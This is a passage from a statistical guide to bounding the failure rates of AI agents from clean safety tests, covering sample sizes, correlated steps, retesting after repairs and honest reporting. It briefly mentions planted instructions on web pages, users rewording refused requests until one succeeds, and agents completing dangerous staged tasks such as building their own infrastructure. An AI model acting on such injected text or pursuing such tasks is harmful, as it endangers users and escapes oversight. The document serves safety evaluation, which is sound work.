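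The forecast depends heavily on the prior. An assessor who gives a 50% probability to the agent never failing, and spreads the rest uniformly, would put the chance of 1,000 clean episodes at 99.9% after the same test. With only a 10% probability of a faultless agent, the chance would still be 99%. As in Salako and Zhao's examples, most of the confidence comes from the prior belief that the system may be free of faults.

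Treating the 500 test episodes and the next 1,000 as one randomly ordered set of 1,500 also gives a prediction without a prior. If eight of the 1,500 failed, the chance that all eight fell among the last 1,000 would be about 4%. With seven, it would be about 6%. So with 95% confidence, at most seven of the next 1,000 episodes will contain a failure. This form is often the most useful for an operator deciding how many incidents to prepare for.

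These calculations assume that the episodes in use are independent. If a popular web page carries a planted instruction, hundreds of users' agents may read it on the same day. For the same θ, shared causes like this make a period with no failures more likely, but they also make failures cluster when they occur.

### Many attempts at one goal

Repeated attempts at the same goal raise a further problem, because an agent may keep some of its progress between attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* works out how much this matters for dangerous tasks that an agent must complete in stages, such as setting up its own infrastructure. In these tests, success is the harmful outcome, so a clean record means the agent failed every time.

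Testers divide the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state just before each one, and see whether it gets past. The paper reanalyses results that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024, in which two of Google's Gemini models failed all ten unguided attempts at each of four milestones. From these results, it calculates how many attempts can be allowed in real use while keeping the chance of completing the whole task below 1%, with 97.5% confidence.

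In the worst case compatible with the record, the success chance p is the same at all four milestones. All 40 attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^40, which equals 2.5% when p is 8.8%. At that value, the chance of four successes in a row is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.

If any failure sends the agent back to the start, it can finish only by passing all four milestones in a row. In B attempts, such a run can end at B − 3 points, so the chance of completion is at most (B − 3)/16,600. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact calculation by computer extends the limit to 185.

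If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes, and they don't have to be consecutive. If each attempt, meaning one try at one milestone, has an 8.8% chance of success, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven. The same 40 failures therefore certify only ten attempts, which is a very small budget.

Many agents are closer to the second case. Files, saved passwords and running servers normally survive a failed attempt, and an agent with a memory feature can write down what it tried. Testers who cannot show that a failure erases progress should use the smaller figure.

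Both figures assume that the agent's chance of passing the next milestone never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before and whatever is in the agent's memory. An agent that reads an error message and tries a better command on its next attempt could violate this assumption. So could a hidden factor that affects every attempt in the same way, as in the two-step coin example. Suppose the agent passes every milestone when one property of the environment is present, which happens 8.8% of the time, and passes none when it is absent. Each milestone tested separately from a fresh start would still have an 8.8% success rate, but the agent would complete all four in four attempts 8.8% of the time, rather than once in 16,600.

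The test does not check the assumption, but a tester could partly check it by giving the agent its notes from earlier failures and seeing whether it does better. The prepared starting points are another weakness because the agent may reach a milestone by a different route, or in a better position, than the testers arranged. The paper cites 2024 work by Højmark and colleagues in which milestone-based estimates sometimes understated how often agents completed the whole task.

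The same caution applies to the running example when a user repeats a request that the agent has refused. If every try is a fresh episode with the same wording, the chance of at least one failure in 100 tries is at most 45%. But a user who rewords the request after each refusal is searching for a version that works, and the 500 clean episodes do not bound the failure rate for the version they find.

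Any projection to repeated use also assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same as in the test. In the earlier example with 5 money-moving episodes, the bound for such tasks was 45%. If they make up 10% of the agent's work after release, the bound for an average episode in use is 4.5% instead of 0.6%. Over ten episodes of the agent's work after release, the chance of at least one failure could then be as high as 37%.

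## Planning the test and reporting the result

Before running the test, testers should write down the claim they want to support, including the tasks, the episode length, what counts as a failure and the highest failure rate the developer would accept. They can then work out how large the test has to be.

### How many clean episodes a claim needs

Solving (1 − θ)^N = 0.05 for N gives the number of clean episodes that support a given θ at 95% confidence:

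N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − θ), rounded up.

For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05.

| Claim about θ | Clean episodes at 95% confidence | Clean episodes at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 299 | 459 |
| At most 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| At most 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The running example has 500 episodes, about a sixth of the number needed to claim a failure rate below 0.1%. Claiming a rate below 0.01% takes about 1.2 million steps, at 40 steps per episode. The table assumes independent episodes and a perfect checker. If the checker catches only 80% of failing episodes, every sample size in the table rises by a quarter.

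These are minimum sizes, and an agent that only just meets the target will nearly always fail the test. If θ is 0.05%, half the target of 0.1%, the agent has a 22% chance of completing 2,995 episodes without a failure. At 0.01%, the chance is still only 74%. A developer can raise the odds by planning a larger test that allows one failure. For a claim of 0.1%, that test needs 4,742 episodes, and an agent with a θ of 0.01% would pass it 92% of the time.

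Bounding a failure rate is easier than showing that it has fallen. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how far a clean result shifts the odds between a given failure rate and half that rate, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. If trials are independent, clean results on all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, multiply the odds of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate by about 14. They multiply the odds of a 0.05% rate over a 0.1% rate by only 1.3. By Kaur's formula, multiplying the latter odds by 10 would take about 4,600 clean trials.

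For very rare failures, no practical number of clean trials is enough. With at most 100,000 trials, a clean result cannot shift the odds even twofold if the higher of the two rates is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For such failures, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence or using tests that separate safe systems from unsafe ones more sharply. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed attack then gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a failure rate of 0.1%. If the attack succeeds 90% of the time against both, its failure gives no evidence about whether the system is safe. These success rates are illustrative, and testers would need examples of safe and unsafe agents to measure real ones. Such a test helps them decide which kind of agent they have, but it does not bound θ in ordinary use.

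### More episodes or longer ones

Testers can divide a fixed number of steps into many short episodes or a few long ones. The table applies Kish's formula, with ρ = 0.1, to several ways of dividing 20,000 clean steps.

| Steps per episode | Episodes | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 10,526 | 0.028% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 6,897 | 0.043% |
| 40 | 500 | 4,082 | 0.073% |
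| 100 | 200 | 1,835 | 0.16% |
| 400 | 50 | 489 | 0.61% |

Short episodes give a much lower per-step bound, but each episode also has a fixed cost. Testers have to write a task, build an environment and perhaps set up accounts. Let c_e be the cost of starting an episode and c_s the cost of a step. N episodes of m steps cost N(c_e + c_s·m) and are worth Nm/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent steps. Dividing the cost by the effective sample size gives the cost of one effective step:

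(c_e/m + c_s)(1 − ρ + mρ) = c_e(1 − ρ)/m + c_s·ρ·m + c_e·ρ + c_s(1 − ρ).

Only the first two terms on the right depend on m. The first falls as episodes get longer and the second rises, and their sum is smallest where they are equal:

m = √[(c_e/c_s)(1 − ρ)/ρ].

If starting an episode costs as much as ten steps and ρ is 0.1, the best episode length is √90, or about 9.5 steps. The running example would then cost as much as 25,000 steps. The same budget would cover 1,250 episodes of ten steps, which have an effective sample size of 6,579. That would lower the bound on p from 0.073% to 0.046%. Forty steps would be the best length if starting an episode cost as much as 178 steps, as it might if a person has to write each task by hand.

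Survey designers face the same choice. Aliaga and Ren (2006) describe household surveys in which organisers must list the households in each selected area before interviewing anyone there. The best number of interviews per area depends on the same two quantities, the cost ratio and the correlation.

A rough estimate of ρ is enough to use the formula. An error of a factor of four in ρ changes the best episode length by roughly a factor of two, and in this example, episodes twice or half as long as the best length raise the cost per effective step by only about 12%. Rutterford and colleagues mention that planners often choose a deliberately high ρ as a quick safeguard, at the risk of an unnecessarily large trial. For an agent test, a high ρ favours more and shorter episodes.

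The formula treats all steps as equally risky, though, which is a serious limitation. Cutting a 40-step task off at step 10 removes the steps where the context is fullest and a delayed fault would show. It also doesn't tighten the bound for whole tasks, because four ten-step stretches bounded at 0.15% each add up to 0.6%, the same bound that 500 full episodes give without any assumption about later steps.

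Testers should therefore run full-length episodes whenever the claim is about whole tasks, and use the formula only when they want a per-step rate and have good evidence that risk does not rise during a run. If real tasks vary in length, the test should include the long ones.

Testers could also save a run at step 30 and launch many continuations from that point, which lets them observe late steps without rerunning the early ones. But the continuations share their first 30 steps, so the ceiling of 1/ρ applies to them too. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), a paper on where to place checks in a multi-stage process, gives an example in which 500 continuations with a correlation of 0.2 provide only about as much information as five independent ones.

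### When a failure appears

If testers fixed the number of episodes in advance and one of them fails, the exact bound is the θ that solves

(1 − θ)^N + Nθ(1 − θ)^(N − 1) = 0.05.

The left side is the chance of at most one failure. For small θ, the solution is about 4.74/N, so 4.74 replaces the 3 in the rule of three.

| Failing episodes | Constant | Bound on θ from 500 episodes | Episodes needed for θ ≤ 0.1% |
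|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.60% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 0.95% | 4,742 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 1.3% | 6,294 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 1.5% | 7,752 |

The table is valid only if the failures did not influence the size of the test. In a similar table by GS and colleagues, bounding the failure rate at 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 episodes with no failures, or 77 with one. They suggest saving effort by enlarging the sample only while a pass remains feasible. But if testers extend the test after one failure, an agent with a true failure rate of 5% has a 9.9% chance of passing at 45 episodes and a further 4.6% chance of passing at 77. The total is 14.5%, above the stated 10%, and more extensions would raise it further.

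Testers can avoid this by running every planned episode whatever happens, or by planning one extension and dividing the permitted error between the two decisions. With the extension plan, the agent would pass the 0.6% claim at 95% confidence with 616 clean episodes, or with one failure in 931.

Testers can validly base the bound on only the clean episodes since the last failure if they fix the total number of episodes in advance and always use this final streak. The last n episodes are all clean with probability (1 − θ)^n, wherever the earlier failures fell. The bound is invalid if the streak determines when testing stops. Suppose a tester restarts the count after every failure and stops at 500 clean episodes in a row. An agent that fails in 1% of episodes will eventually reach that streak, after about 15,000 episodes on average. The tester would then report a bound of 0.6%, although the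 full record contained about 150 failures. Choosing between the streak and the full record after seeing both is also invalid, because the tester will pick whichever gives the lower bound.

Pooling different versions of an agent can also hide a problem. Suppose 400 of the 500 clean episodes came from an earlier version and 100 from the version the developer wants to release. The pooled bound of 0.6% applies to the average failure rate of the two versions, weighted by their number of episodes. The new version's 100 clean episodes support a bound of only 3%. A developer who applies the pooled bound to the new version is assuming that it is no worse than the old one, which the test was supposed to establish. A new system prompt, a new tool or a change in the monitoring software can also alter the failure rate, so each of them counts as a new version.

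A clean record can also result from reclassifying a failure. A reviewer looks at the one flagged episode, decides that the agent's action was harmless, and the bound drops from 0.95% to 0.6%. The reviewer may be right, but people rarely re-examine the unflagged episodes with the same care, so the second look can only lower the count. Kaur points out that the scoring rule defines the event being counted, and therefore the rate. If testers change the rule after seeing a result, they should apply the new rule to all 500 episodes. If they keep the rule but dispute the verdict on the flagged episode, they should publish both bounds and describe the episode. Testers who discard episodes because the environment crashed should define a crash beforehand and apply the definition without looking at whether the agent behaved well.

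### Testing again after a repair

A developer who finds a failure will usually try to fix it and test again. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, study this problem for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Showing with 99% confidence that the software failed on at most 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor had to shut down) required 4,603 clean demands. The regulator would not accept software with a known fault, however good the statistics, so any failure meant a repair and a new test.

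One proposal was to treat the repaired software as completely new and set the same test again. Littlewood and Wright show that this can be too lenient, even though it gives no credit for the clean demands before the failure. Testers who start afresh also discard the evidence from the failure, and a failure early in the first test is evidence that the software, or the team that wrote it, is poor. Even unrepaired software would eventually pass if testers repeated the test often enough.

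They propose two rules, both of which start from a uniform prior on the failure rate and assume that the repair did not change that rate. The bound rule keeps the original target and sets the total number of demands needed to support it, given the number of failures so far. With one failure, the total is 6,635. If the software failed on demand 1,000, it would have to pass another 5,635. If it failed on demand 4,602, the last demand of the first test, it would have to pass only 2,033 more, which is fewer than the original test required.

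The prediction rule states the target as a forecast instead, for example a 99% chance that the next 46 demands all succeed. This also takes 4,602 clean demands at first, but one failure raises the total to 9,229, so even a failure on the last demand of the first test requires 4,627 more. Littlewood and Wright prove that under this rule the next test is always longer than the one before, provided that the forecast covers more than one demand. They prefer the rule for safety-critical systems, partly for this reason and partly because users care about how the system will perform.

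The table applies the three approaches to the running example. The original 500 clean episodes correspond to a forecast of a 95% chance that the next 26 will be clean. The last column gives the chance that an agent with a true θ of 0.6% passes either the first test or a second one, assuming the repair changed nothing.

| Approach | Further clean episodes if episode 200 failed | Further clean episodes if episode 500 failed | Chance of passing within two tests |
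|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same test | 500 | 500 | 9.8% |
| Bound rule | 593 | 293 | 7.6% |
| Prediction rule | 815 | 515 | 5.7% |

None of the three keeps the error at 5%, but the prediction rule comes closest.

Neither rule gives credit for a successful repair. Littlewood and Wright defend this by arguing that faults differ enormously in how much they contribute to the failure rate, so removing one may make almost no difference. They also admit that their model does not allow for a repair that makes the software much worse.

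That weakness matters more for AI agents. A programmer can often confine a repair to a few lines of code, but retraining a model to avoid one kind of failure can change its behaviour on every task. The prediction rule offers some protection that doesn't depend on its assumptions. It always requires more clean episodes after the repair than the original test did, so those episodes support the original bound on their own. The bound rule can require fewer. If episode 500 failed, the repaired agent would pass after 293 clean episodes, which on their own support a bound of only 1%.

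Testers who run agents in parallel, or in batches sorted by type of task, have to finish the whole batch before they count failures. Littlewood and Wright give this advice for the reactor tests, which were grouped by type of accident. Stopping at the first failure in a sorted sequence gives a misleading count, because the tasks completed by then are not a random sample of the batch.

### What to report

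A reader can check a bound only if the report gives the figures behind it. For a clean agent test, these are:

- the definition of a failure, with the date on which the testers fixed it, and the share of tasks that the agent completed
- the number of episodes, N, the exact version of the agent, and any failures, repairs or discarded episodes
- the distribution of episode lengths, m, including the shortest and longest
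- the number of distinct tasks and of separate environments
- the checker's sensitivity, as the number of planted failures it caught out of the number planted
- the value of ρ, if the claim uses one, and the data behind it
- the bounds on p at ρ = 0 and ρ = 1, next to the bound on θ
- the intended use, including how many episodes users will run, how long they will be and how closely the test tasks match them.

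Task completion belongs on the list because an agent can look safe simply by failing to do its task. One policy that GS and colleagues tested for controlling a simulated ant exceeded its safety budget in 99.8% of noise-free episodes. When they added a little noise to its observations, it exceeded the budget in none of 10,000 episodes, but it failed its task in 94% of them. It presumably stayed within budget because most episodes ended before much safety cost had built up.

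Rutterford and colleagues add that readers need to know whether the analysts adjusted their estimate of ρ for other variables, because adjustment can lower it considerably and published reports often don't say whether they did. For example, an analyst who removes the differences between easy and hard tasks before estimating ρ gets a value that is too low for a mixed set of tasks. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* is a good model for presenting a correlation because it gives both the largest value measured between neighbouring runs (0.055) and the results under a stronger assumed dependence. Its figures concern whole runs rather than steps, however.

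Whether the bound applies depends on the intended use. Strigini and Littlewood define statistical testing as testing in which a random process produces each case with the probability it would have in real use. If the testers wrote the tasks themselves, the report should explain how they chose them, because the bound then covers a mix of tasks that users may never produce.

### The same test, written up twice

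A developer could describe the running example like this:

> In safety testing, our agent took 20,000 actions, and none were harmful. We are 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 6,600 of its actions are harmful.

The arithmetic is correct if all 20,000 steps are independent, which they are not. Suppose that the 500 episodes used 500 different tasks and that the checker caught 45 of 50 planted failures. A supported version would be longer:

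> Version 3.2 of the agent ran 500 episodes, each on a different task that we drew at random from customers' requests. Every episode began in a fresh environment and lasted 40 steps. We counted an episode as a failure if the agent deleted, changed or sent data that its task did not involve. Our checker flagged none of the 500 and caught 45 of 50 failures we had planted in other records. We discarded no episodes and changed nothing during the test. With 95% confidence, at most 0.94% of such episodes contain a failure. The same limit applies to the share of harmful steps. That limit would be 0.024% if steps were independent, but we have no evidence that they are. The agent completed 81% of the tasks. The result does not cover longer runs, agents that keep a memory between tasks, or users who try to provoke a failure.

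The limit on harmful steps in the supported version is about sixty times higher than in the misleading one, and both come from the same test. A reviewer can look for these signs of an unsupported claim:

- The implied sample size is the number of steps. Dividing 3 by a 95% bound from a clean test gives the number of trials that the developer treated as independent. For 1 in 6,600, this is about 20,000. For 0.94%, it is about 320, which is below the number of episodes because the bound allows for failures that the checker missed.
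- The rate is per action, but customers will hand the agent whole tasks.
- The report mentions no harmful actions but does not explain what would have counted as one, or who looked.
- The number of tasks is missing, or much smaller than the number of episodes.
- The report refers to "the agent" without a version, or to a clean period that starts on an unexplained date.
- The claim covers a year of use or a longer run, with no assumption that connects it to the test.

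A report could pass all these checks and still omit an episode that ended badly. To detect such an omission, a reviewer can ask for the list of planned episodes, dated before the test began, and compare it with the records.
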